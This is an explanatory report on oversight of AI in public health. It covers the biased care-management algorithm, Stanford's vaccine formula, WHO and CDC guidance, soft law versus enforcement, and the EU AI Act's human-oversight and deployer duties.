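People who work in public health use AI to look for outbreaks, decide who gets scarce vaccines or extra care, review research and design policy. Any mistake can affect a whole population. They seldom get to test these tools as directly as a hospital, which can switch off its stroke tool for a shift and see what happens to each scan.

Suppose a health department uses software to detect outbreaks from laboratory reports in 100 counties. One county's laboratory changes its computer system and stops sending results, so the software shows no infections there, which looks like good news. No doctor compares this output with a patient, and the people who fall ill don't know that the software should have issued a warning. Someone has to look for such errors deliberately, for example by checking each week that every laboratory has reported.

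### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital to examine a widely used algorithm.

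The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the next year. Cost is easy to measure, and sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to possible causes such as poor transport, work and childcare demands, mistrust and discrimination. A patient who can't take time off for appointments costs less than an equally ill patient who can, so she gets a lower score.

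The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The developer had already excluded race from the inputs, and a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the disparity, because Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection with no such gap in health, and the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no programme can know in advance. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome.

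| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients has a reason to prefer the first algorithm, while one that wants to help the sickest patients should choose the third. This is a decision about the purpose of the programme, so the people who run it should make it rather than leave it to a software company.

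The programme also had human review. For every patient above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit. Of those who eventually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on matters such as insurance and where patients lived, but a doctor who considers one patient at a time can't see how ill that patient is compared with others who have the same score.

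When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Together they tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. The researchers caution that other developers may be less cooperative.

### Seven doses for 1,300 doctors

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Stanford Medicine had about 1,300 residents (doctors in training) and fellows, many of whom treated Covid patients. Seven of the 1,300 made the list, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020).

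*Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (Route Fifty, 2020) reports that a chief resident told colleagues in an email that they had been disadvantaged by being young and by having no assigned "location" to enter into the vaccine calculation. Residents move between units, so a doctor who worked on several Covid wards could count as working on none. Stanford declined to confirm the details.

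Stanford administrators at first blamed the vaccine algorithm. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) reports that it used no machine learning and only applied rules that people had written. Experts interviewed for the article thought the rules aimed to prevent deaths more than infections, which would favour older staff, and ignored who was seeing Covid patients. In a letter quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), the chief residents wrote that many of them knew senior faculty who had worked from home since March.

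Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that before using the tool, Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training into it. Counting the names on the list by job would have been an even simpler check. Stanford's leaders apologised for not acting "more swiftly to address the errors", which suggests someone had noticed the problem before residents protested on 18 December. Within a week, Stanford had a new method that gave more weight to exposure to Covid in clinical settings, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

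The residents could see who was getting vaccinated and were organised enough to object. Patients whom the care-management algorithm ranked too low couldn't compare their treatment with others' in this way, and probably didn't know they had a score. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that such a system is fair.

| Stage | Care-management algorithm | Vaccine formula |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ask whether cost is a fair measure of need | Choose between preventing deaths and preventing infections, and ask residents where they work |
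| Testing | Compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score are | Run the formula on the staff list and count the doses by job |
| Adoption | Repeat the comparison on the hospital's own patients | Have someone outside the design team approve the list |
| Use | Doctors can add individual patients but can't see the pattern | Leaders can stop the list before anyone gets a dose |
| Monitoring | Check each year who enrols and how ill they are | Too late for the first 5,000 doses |

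The best stage to correct the care-management algorithm was design, because any later check that measured only cost would have shown no problem. The vaccine formula needed a trial run, which would have exposed its mistake even if its designers had thought their rules were fair.

### Risks at each stage of making policy

WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) covers AI across the whole health policy cycle, from deciding what the problem is to changing or ending a policy. The table gives some of the risks the paper lists, with invented examples.

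| Stage of policy | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Missing groups, old biases, oversimplification, fabricated evidence | A model ranks snakebite as a minor problem because few victims reach a hospital with electronic records |
| Designing a solution | Too much weight on what is measurable, effects on other policies overlooked, affected people left out | A model recommends closing a clinic to save money, without counting the bus journeys this would cause |
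| Carrying it out | Unequal access, gaming, cyberattacks, poor performance in new conditions | Clinics rewarded for short waiting lists stop adding patients to them |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Confusion about causes, feedback loops, intrusive surveillance | Inspectors find more violations wherever the model sends them, so it keeps sending them there |
| Adjusting or ending it | Reluctance to change course, gradual drift from the original aim, ending a policy that works | A model trained before a new vaccine existed keeps recommending school closures |

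Some risks apply throughout. Officials who rely on AI for long enough may lose the ability to challenge it, and it may be unclear whether the developer, the policymaker or the people carrying out the policy should answer for harm. WHO also warns against substituting one measurement for another, which was the flaw in the care-management algorithm.

### Checks before and during use

WHO wants AI tools to go through a structured appraisal before deployment and suggests three methods. A readiness review scores how mature the technology is. An algorithmic impact assessment considers the social and ethical effects, including who might lose out. A pilot then tests the tool on a small scale. WHO is inconsistent about how optional these methods are. It writes that the appraisal "may include" them, but elsewhere lists impact assessments among the things governments should build into human oversight.

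A readiness review would not have stopped the care-management algorithm, because it was a mature product that predicted costs well. A pilot would also have missed the problem unless someone compared how ill the chosen patients were. An impact assessment was the most likely to catch it, provided the assessors asked what the score measured, who would lose out if that measure was wrong, and how anyone would find out. WHO doesn't specify what questions an assessment should cover, who should carry it out, or what result should stop a project, so a ministry could complete one and learn very little.

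During use, WHO recommends three kinds of human control:

- **Human verification.** WHO encourages "living" evidence reviews, which researchers keep updating as new studies appear. Software can find the studies, but people check them and look for gaps.
- **Decision gateways.** WHO lists "human-in-the-loop decision gateways" without defining them. Presumably these are points where work must stop until a person approves the next step. For example, a health department might not issue advice based on an outbreak forecast until a named epidemiologist has signed it off.
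- **Multidisciplinary panels.** Their members judge whether the methods are sound, whether the result is relevant to the policy and whether it raises ethical problems. WHO suggests including people from fields such as sociology, anthropology, psychology and ethics.

A panel can examine the whole pattern of results, which the doctors in the care-management programme couldn't do. But a panel is too slow for a fast outbreak if its members have to meet before anyone can act on an alert. They could agree beforehand which alerts a duty epidemiologist may act on alone, and review those decisions afterwards. WHO also calls for audits after deployment and for arrangements to restrict or retire a tool when priorities change.

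### Epistemic injustice

WHO uses the term "epistemic injustice" for treating some people's knowledge as worth less than it is because of who they are or the form their knowledge takes. Checking the data won't solve this problem, and AI can make it worse because it works best with large digital datasets, which mostly come from rich and powerful institutions. Local experience, Indigenous knowledge and what communities know about themselves may never enter the system.

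Suppose a ministry uses a model to decide where to build a maternity clinic, and the model estimates demand from past hospital visits. Women in one valley rarely go to the hospital because the road floods for four months a year, so the model estimates low demand in the place that may need a clinic most. A local midwife could easily explain this, but her explanation isn't in the data, and an official might dismiss it as an anecdote.

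Human review doesn't automatically help, because a statistician could verify every figure in the model and still approve the wrong site. WHO suggests discussing results in forums where affected people can take part, which would help if those people can change the decision. Before choosing a site, the ministry could ask people in each area what the model has missed, and publish its reasons if it rejects what they say.

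Officials also should not defer to local knowledge on every question, because a community that is right about the road may be wrong about whether a vaccine is safe. WHO wants officials to weigh both kinds of evidence but gives no method for when they conflict.

### What CDC asks of people who use research agents

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published more specific advice on AI agents that plan a research task, search the web in several steps and write a report with citations. CDC evaluated these "deep research" tools internally in 2025, then wrote *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* (12 March 2026) for state, tribal, local and territorial health agencies.

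CDC suggests using them for well-defined questions with plenty of public sources, such as a comparison of state laws. It advises against them when:

- the sources are behind a paywall or contain sensitive personal data;
- the task needs precise statistics, such as the incidence of a disease;
- the task needs legal, clinical or ethical judgment;
- the agency needs a comprehensive literature review;
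- there isn't enough time for an expert to check the result.

The last condition matters because staff will be most tempted to use a fast tool during an emergency, when they have the least time to check it.

A qualified reviewer should verify the sources, facts and conclusions before anyone uses or releases the report, and a person should be accountable for the final product. CDC also suggests that an expert review the instructions given to the tool, and that staff save them and track the outputs. Agencies should state the limits of the work and disclose significant uses of generative AI.

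This is clearer than most of WHO's advice, but following it could take a long time. CDC's acting chief AI officer, Travis Hoppe, said in FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* that staff commonly spend three or four hours looking into a subject. If an agent's report has 60 citations and each takes four minutes to check, verification alone takes four hours. The reviewer could save time by checking only the claims that affect the decision and a random sample of the rest.

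Checking citations also doesn't reveal what the agent missed. A reviewer could list five important studies before opening the report, then check how many it includes. If two are missing, she should search further herself. CDC gives no error rate from its evaluation, so agencies can't tell from the guidance how often to expect such gaps.

One of CDC's examples conflicts with its advice. The guidance lists interpreting laws as a reason to avoid these tools, but a sample prompt asks the agent to decide whether CDC may legally agree to a contract's terms. The example's stated purpose is only to identify points for a lawyer to review, yet an agency that copied the prompt would be asking for the kind of judgment CDC says to leave to professionals.

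A companion guide, CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, treats a lack of capacity for human review as a sign that an agency isn't ready for generative AI. In one example, a state health department used AI to summarise planning meetings in about 1.5 hours, compared with an estimated seven hours per session for manual review. Staff still extracted the main quotations, clarified poor audio and confirmed the themes. CDC notes that its principles "are not requirements" for state and local agencies.

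### Which binding rules apply

Device law usually doesn't cover these systems because they aren't intended to diagnose or treat a particular patient. Other laws apply to some of them, mostly systems that affect identifiable people.

The US health department issued a rule in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The rule required health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It would probably have covered the care-management algorithm, which was racially biased without using race as an input, because the algorithm used age and sex. The rule probably wouldn't cover a formula for vaccinating a hospital's own staff, although employment law might.

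The White House budget office has also instructed federal agencies, in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, to test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact and provide human oversight. The memorandum applies to CDC but not to a county health department that follows CDC's advice.

New legislation has concentrated on other uses. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Regulation*, state legislators introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care in 2025, focusing on matters such as telling patients about AI, bias, clinicians' accountability and insurers' decisions. As of the law firm's 2026 review, Congress had passed no significant law directly affecting AI in health care.

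The text of the EU AI Act goes further. It classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care, or if they triage emergency patients. Once the relevant duties apply, public bodies will have to assess how such systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. But the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a formula like Stanford's would probably fall outside it. WHO's definition of AI is broader and includes systems that apply logical rules to stored information.

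EU data protection law adds safeguards when a system makes a significant decision about a person without human involvement. It offers little protection when a model forecasts infections from anonymous totals, or when an agent summarises research for a minister. A county that uses a research agent to help plan for heatwaves may therefore have no AI-specific legal duty to check the agent's work, even if thousands of people depend on the plan.

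## Whether guidance without enforcement is followed

A county that uses a research agent to plan for heatwaves might check the agent's work because CDC advises it to, even though nobody can penalise the county for not checking. Much of the oversight of health AI depends on organisations voluntarily following such advice.

### What WHO can require of governments

WHO's members are states, so WHO has no direct authority over hospitals or companies. WHO's *Constitution* (1946) gives the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, three ways to act.

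| Instrument | Vote needed | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention or agreement (Articles 19 and 20) | Two thirds | States that accept it through their own legal procedures | Tobacco control convention |
| Regulations (Articles 21 and 22) | Simple majority | Every member that doesn't opt out in time | International Health Regulations, on the spread of disease |
| Recommendation (Article 23) | Simple majority | Nobody | Code of practice on recruiting health workers from abroad |

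After the Assembly adopts a convention, each member has 18 months to decide whether to accept it, and must give reasons if it doesn't. Regulations bind a government even if it does nothing, but they can cover only a short list of subjects, including standards for diagnostic procedures and for the safety of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products" in international trade. The stroke tool might count as a diagnostic procedure on a generous reading, but an ambient scribe would not. A convention could cover both, since the Assembly can adopt one on any matter within WHO's competence.

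The AI guidance ranks below all three. WHO's staff and outside experts wrote it, and the Assembly never adopted it, so it isn't even a formal recommendation. A government that ignores it breaks no commitment to WHO. Even a convention would depend mostly on national governments to enforce it, because WHO can't fine a state, and a hospital would have new duties only once its own country had legislated.

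### Where member states stand

Nobody has formally proposed such a convention in WHO's recent debates on AI. In *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), WHO's Director-General told the Executive Board, which prepares the Assembly's work, that AI had outpaced regulators in many settings. He said member states wanted harmonised global standards and help building regulatory capacity. He asked the Board to note the report and advise on the scope, priorities and partnerships of a new strategy, but not on whether any standard should be binding.

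Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’* reports that the Board's members wanted different things. Bulgaria, speaking for the European Union, wanted WHO to lead efforts to harmonise rules. Israel proposed regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test products under supervision. Cameroon, speaking for the African Region, was more concerned about who owns health data. Many poorer countries fear that foreign companies will train models on their patients' records and sell the products back to them. Barbados wanted governments to treat health data as a "national asset".

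These positions are compatible, because a common testing standard wouldn't stop a country from controlling its data. But countries that care most about ownership have little reason to support a testing standard if they get nothing on data in return.

The World Health Assembly discussed the subject in May 2026. In *Intervention by the SEARO Officer-in-Charge during Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, Boehme (2026) spoke for all six WHO regional directors and warned that "harmonization must not mean homogenization". That leaves each country free to decide how much of a global standard to adopt. The Assembly passed 13 resolutions, but AI governance is not among the subjects listed in WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update 23 May 2026* (2026).

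AI did come up in resolutions on other subjects. In the resolution on teleradiology (the remote reading of scans), member states stressed patient safety and clinical oversight, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* notes that none of the resolutions is binding. The United States, where many developers of health AI are based, did not attend the assembly.

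The next step is a global strategy on digital health for 2028–2033. In 2025, the Assembly extended the current strategy to 2027 and asked for a new one. Consultations ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to Transform Health, a campaign coalition that wants the new strategy to move "from vision to implementation". The draft is due to go to the Board in January 2027 and to the Assembly later that year.

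The coalition has reason to worry about implementation. WHO's *DG Report on Global Strategy on Digital Health 2020–2025* (2025) says that of 67 countries that reported in 2023, 75 per cent had an active or recently updated digital health strategy, but only 27 per cent had a fully costed one.

WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization are working on ways to benchmark health AI. They scheduled a meeting of their joint initiative for September 2026 in Hangzhou, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health* (2026). This work could matter more to hospitals than the strategy, because hospitals can write benchmarks into contracts.

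### A voluntary code after 16 years

WHO's code on recruiting health workers gives some idea of what a recommendation can achieve. The World Health Assembly adopted it in 2010 to discourage rich countries from solving their staff shortages at the expense of poor countries. An expert group reviewed it before the 2026 Assembly.

Health Policy Watch summarises the experts' verdict as "it is not working". The experts wrote that rich countries save a great deal on training by recruiting abroad, while the hoped-for investment in poorer countries' health systems has "not materialised". WHO's account of the same review is milder, saying that the experts saw progress in workforce data, migrant workers' rights and the use of the code's principles in national policies, and wanted more support for countries that lose staff.

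Both accounts could be right if governments took the cheaper measures in the code and avoided the most expensive one. Hospitals may well treat AI guidance the same way, since a policy and a committee cost little but following up every patient the stroke tool has cleared costs a lot. The comparison is only suggestive, because recruitment is a different problem from AI oversight and nobody knows how countries would have behaved without the code.

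### Why a company may ignore advice it agrees with

Suppose two companies sell ambient scribes and each would earn £10 million a year. Testing a scribe properly before release costs £2 million. If only one company skips the tests, it gets to market sooner and takes £3 million of its rival's earnings. Every untested scribe also costs each company £2 million, because news of its mistakes puts doctors off all scribes.

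| | Company B tests | Company B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | A earns £8m, B earns £8m | A earns £3m, B earns £11m |
| Company A skips the tests | A earns £11m, B earns £3m | A earns £6m, B earns £6m |

Both companies would do better if they both tested than if neither did. But each earns £3 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so a voluntary promise to test is unlikely to last. Harm to patients strengthens the case for testing, but the companies will factor it in only if it costs them money.

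The figures are invented, but I. Glenn Cohen described the same pressure to the Harvard Gazette, warning that a "race dynamic" makes ethical problems easier to overlook. He wants standards for health AI and an incentive to adopt them. In this example, an incentive would work if it made skipping the tests at least £3 million less attractive, and it wouldn't have to come from a government.

### Incentives other than legal penalties

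Reputation is the cheapest incentive to follow guidance, but it works only if outsiders can tell who followed it and will take their business elsewhere. Epic released a better sepsis model after independent researchers published poor results for the first, although it is unclear how much the publicity contributed. Hospitals could read those results, but they usually can't see whether a supplier watched doctors use a product before release. Certification can help, and an article listed in Technology and Society's *Access Volume 2, Issue 4, 2021* (2021) presents it as a way to reduce the gap between what sellers and buyers know. However, the Joint Commission's scheme certifies hospitals, not AI products.

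A large buyer can go further and refuse to buy anything that doesn't meet the guidance. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) treats such purchasing rules as a way to change how organisations govern AI. For this to work, the buyer has to matter to the supplier, set a condition specific enough to test, and then test it. The NHS is big enough to do this with AI scribes, but its national registry relies on suppliers to certify themselves. Requiring suppliers to have an oversight policy would also be a weak condition, because any supplier can easily write one. It would be much better to require that doctors can hear the recording behind each statement in the note, since a buyer can check this in five minutes.

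Professional norms affect doctors more than developers, because most software engineers have no licence to lose. At the 2026 Assembly, the World Health Professions Alliance's *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026), made on behalf of groups representing 47 million professionals, called for licensed clinicians to keep "final clinical authority". A norm like this works best when most of the profession accepts it, colleagues notice when someone breaks it, and a licensing body is willing to act. Doctors sign AI scribe notes alone, so colleagues seldom know which doctors have read them. A government can also weaken licensing enforcement, as Utah did when it promised not to enforce some conduct rules against physicians who serve only as named prescribers.

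Malpractice insurers could charge less to practices that give doctors time to review AI output. An insurer would have to verify the review time and expect it to reduce claims. It would need claims data that identify errors involving AI, which are hard to collect when people find such errors by luck, as happened with the London patient given a false diabetes diagnosis. The discount would also have to be large enough to justify the doctors' time, since a practice wouldn't give each doctor an extra half hour a day to save £500 a year.

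Funders can refuse to pay for research that ignores the guidance. This works if the researchers need the money and the funder is prepared to withdraw it. It doesn't affect companies that pay for their own work, unless they want access to public datasets, which WHO recommends making conditional.

Guidance may also become law, though legislators may not keep all of its substance. France's parliament turned human warranty into legal duties that were much narrower than what WHO had described. In the United Kingdom, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on health AI on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* says they include continuous monitoring after approval, powers to penalise developers, and possibly a right for patients to know when AI is involved in their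 care. The government has promised legislation, but developers face no penalties under the recommendations themselves. Still, a developer that expects the law within a year or two has a reason to comply early, because redesigning a product later may cost more.

### How many programmes have a way to secure compliance

The largest count of AI soft law comes from Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University. They identified 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, including principles, standards and professional codes, and sorted them by up to 107 variables and themes, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 90 per cent dated from 2017 to 2019, according to Tech Monitor.

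Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports that about two thirds of the programmes, more than 400, had no public mechanism to make sure promises were kept. The researchers had no obvious motive to exaggerate this weakness, since they favour soft law. The subtitle of Marchant and Gutierrez's *Soft Law 2.0* (2023) calls it "agile and effective".

The count is now mainly of historical interest. It covers AI in every field, not just health, and ends before WHO published any of its three main documents on health AI. It also counts mechanisms rather than measuring compliance. A programme might have a public complaints procedure that nobody uses, while one with no stated mechanism might work because every large buyer insists on it.

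According to the Carnegie Council, soft law works better when people see it as legitimate and when someone other than a government can credibly enforce it. People probably see WHO's guidance as legitimate because it comes from a public body that consulted widely, but its enforcement is weak. The Joint Commission could enforce its own AI guidance by making it a condition of accreditation.

### Missing rules and ignored rules

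A hospital that fails to oversee an AI system properly may be breaking a rule, or there may be no rule that applies. These problems look the same to the patient but have different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | An emergency department builds its own risk score, and no regulator reviews it | Write a rule, or make testing a condition of funding |
| Unclear rule | Nobody knows whether the hospital or the developer is liable when the stroke tool misses a stroke | Clarify the law |
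| Rule ignored | Staff use a scribe that lacks the registration the NHS requires | Inspect and penalise |
| Advice ignored | A hospital never tests a tool on its own patients | Use one of the incentives above, or turn the advice into a rule |

BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that risk scores in emergency departments are often developed locally and unregulated, and that generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and also unregulated. Penalties for breaking device rules would therefore not apply to many of the tools that doctors use.

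WHO's European office has the best data on missing and unclear rules. It surveyed the governments of its region, which extends into Central Asia, and 50 of 53 replied. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025) reports these results:

| Answer | Share of the 50 countries |
|---|---|
| Use AI-assisted diagnostics | 64% |
| Use AI chatbots for patients | 50% |
| Have a national AI strategy specifically for health | 8% |
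| Have liability standards for health AI | 8% |
| Call legal uncertainty the main barrier to adoption | 86% |
| Call lack of money a major barrier | 78% |

Thirty-two countries use AI diagnostics and only four have liability standards for health AI, so at least 28 use them without such standards. Patients in those countries may still have rights under general negligence and product liability law, but they might have to go to court to find out how those laws apply.

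The 86 per cent figure suggests that weak rules may hold back good tools as well as let in bad ones. A hospital may decline a useful product because its lawyers can't say who would pay for a mistake. Still, nearly two thirds of the countries already use AI diagnostics, so legal uncertainty has not stopped adoption altogether. These figures come from governments' own answers, and a ministry may know little about what individual hospitals do.

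A second publication, WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026), covers the 27 EU countries. It draws on the same survey, so it isn't evidence of a change over time. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, from the UN's information centre for western Europe, reports that 74 per cent of EU countries use AI diagnostics and 63 per cent use chatbots for patients. About 20 EU countries therefore use AI diagnostics, compared with about 12 of the other 23 countries in the survey, so EU countries are ahead in using AI. Eighty-one per cent of EU countries involve outside groups in deciding how to govern it.

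WHO/Europe asked governments what rules they had, not whether hospitals followed them, so its findings don't show how often people ignore the rules. Surveys that count governance frameworks in US hospitals have a similar limitation.

A rule also has little effect if the regulator can't enforce it. *AI Governance in Health* (Leal, Kohan and Yap, 2025) reviewed eight countries, including Brazil, India, the United States and Zambia, and found persistent gaps between national ambitions and the capacity to enforce them. If a regulator has three people to inspect every hospital in the country, a binding duty may have no more effect than WHO's guidance.

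### The case for soft law and the case against it

Supporters of soft law argue first that technology changes faster than legislation. *Soft Law in International AI Governance* argues that governments are too slow to set up binding international rules with an authority to enforce them. The Council of Europe did adopt a binding treaty on AI and human rights in 2024, but each country then has to join it and change its own laws.

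Soft law can also be slow. In 2025 the Assembly asked for a new digital health strategy, which will start in 2028. General-purpose models may have changed several times by then. Guidance is faster when an agency or a group of experts can issue it without negotiating every sentence with more than 190 governments, as with the FDA's guidance on decision support.

Soft law can also reach further and adapt more easily. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) lists among its strengths that it isn't limited by jurisdiction, has low barriers to entry and allows experiments. A clinic in Zambia can use an American playbook immediately. Hospitals can try different ways of reviewing scribe notes and compare the results, which is harder if the law prescribes one method. A premature law might have required explanations of AI output, which turned out to help doctors less than many people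 expected.

Gutierrez says the most cited weakness of soft law is that it relies on aligned incentives. This leads to uneven compliance, because the organisations that follow voluntary guidance are often those that need it least, such as teaching hospitals with their own data scientists.

Voluntary standards for companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. Under these standards, companies should check orders for dangerous sequences. According to Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, nobody enforces the standards, and although some companies follow them, many do not. Berman wants a binding international agreement. Until there is one, she thinks large economies could make compliance a condition of market access, public contracts and funding, which might turn their standards into global norms.

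Her argument for a treaty is stronger for DNA than for health AI. One careless DNA supplier could endanger people everywhere, however careful the others are, but a hospital that tests its stroke tool protects its own patients even if another hospital does not test its own. Partial compliance therefore does much more good in health care, although it does not protect patients at the second hospital, who probably did not know that the two differed in this way.

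For patients, the most serious objection to guidance without enforcement is that they have no one to complain to. If a practice ignores WHO's guidance and a scribe's error harms a patient, she can't ask a regulator to penalise the practice for breaching the guidance. WHO/Europe's David Novillo Ortiz warned that patients "may have no clear path for recourse". *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist*, a 2025 BMJ blog post, bases its case for independent, enforceable standards partly on public opinion. It cites a UK survey in which 88 per cent of respondents said the government should halt unsafe AI products, and three quarters wanted regulators rather than companies to oversee AI. The survey shows public support for enforcement but doesn't test whether enforcement would make care safer.

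Non-binding guidance seems better suited to questions whose answers are still changing, such as how to display uncertainty or how many notes to sample. A law is more useful where the duty is simple and an organisation saves money by ignoring it. A requirement to log what the stroke tool displayed and what the radiologist did next would probably still make sense in ten years, whatever model the tool uses.

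### Whether following the guidance protects patients

No published study appears to have measured whether organisations that follow AI oversight guidance harm fewer patients than those that don't. A simple comparison would be misleading because well-run hospitals are more likely to follow guidance and probably have fewer accidents for other reasons, such as having more nurses. As with recalls, these hospitals might also report more errors because they look harder for them.

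A fairer test would assign the guidance at random. Suppose 40 practices use the same AI scribe. Half of them, chosen at random, get money and staff time to follow the guidance now, and the rest get the same help a year later. During that year, with patients' consent, independent clinicians compare a sample of signed notes from every practice with recordings of the consultations and count the serious errors. The clinicians don't know which practices have had the help.

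If the guidance halved the rate of serious errors from 1 to 0.5 per cent of notes, the researchers would need about 4,700 notes in each group, or about 235 per practice, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes per note, checking both groups would take roughly 780 hours. If the rate fell only to 0.7 per cent, they would need about 14,700 notes in each group and 2,450 hours of checking. Both sample sizes are minimums, because notes from the same practice tend to have similar faults, which makes each extra note less informative.

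A national health service could afford this, though a single practice couldn't. If the researchers also recorded how much of the guidance each practice followed, they might learn whether the help changed what practices did and whether errors fell as a result.

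## Product regulation as a means of enforcement

A developer can ignore WHO's guidance and still sell an AI tool for stroke. If the developer breaks medical device law, however, a regulator can take the tool off the market. Product regulation can therefore enforce some of the practices that guidance only recommends, but it applies mainly to developers and only to the products it covers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

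The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the device before sale. That includes the stroke tool, because the EU requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists high-risk uses that need not involve a device, such as triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes usually falls in neither group.

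Article 14 tells the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
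- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the developer of the stroke tool might build the button that cancels a page and instruct hospitals to keep a radiologist on call. An instruction is cheaper than a redesign, so whoever assesses the tool should check whether an ordinary hospital could follow it overnight.

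Article 14 is firmer than IMDRF's ten principles, none of which mentions an override or a stop function, but it doesn't require a person to review each output, such as each mammogram reading. The Act requires that only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys an AI system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Of the four things an overseer needs, the two articles clearly cover information, competence and authority. They don't mention time, although a court could read "support"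 to include it.

The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. That is too short to trace faults that take a long time to detect. A hospital that scans 100 patients a month needs about 14 months to detect a fall in the stroke tool's sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent. By then, this rule would have allowed it to delete more than half of the logs it needs to work out when the fall began. Other laws may require it to keep the logs for longer, but the hospital would be wise to keep them for at least two years.

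After a system is sold, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. Some of the data may come from deployers. However, the Act doesn't guarantee the provider access to patients' final diagnoses, and without them the provider of a stroke-detection tool can't count the strokes the tool missed.

### How large the fines are

Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000, which might be less than the cost of testing its product properly. The authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall its system, which is a stronger threat to a company of that size than the fine.

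Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A public hospital that assigns untrained staff to oversee the stroke tool could therefore clearly breach Article 26 without being fined, while a private hospital could be fined for the same breach.

### How the Act fits with device law

A developer doesn't need two approvals. The independent body that assesses the stroke tool under the EU's Medical Device Regulation is supposed to check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure, and the developer can keep one set of technical documents and one monitoring plan. Injuries are still reported under device law. For devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

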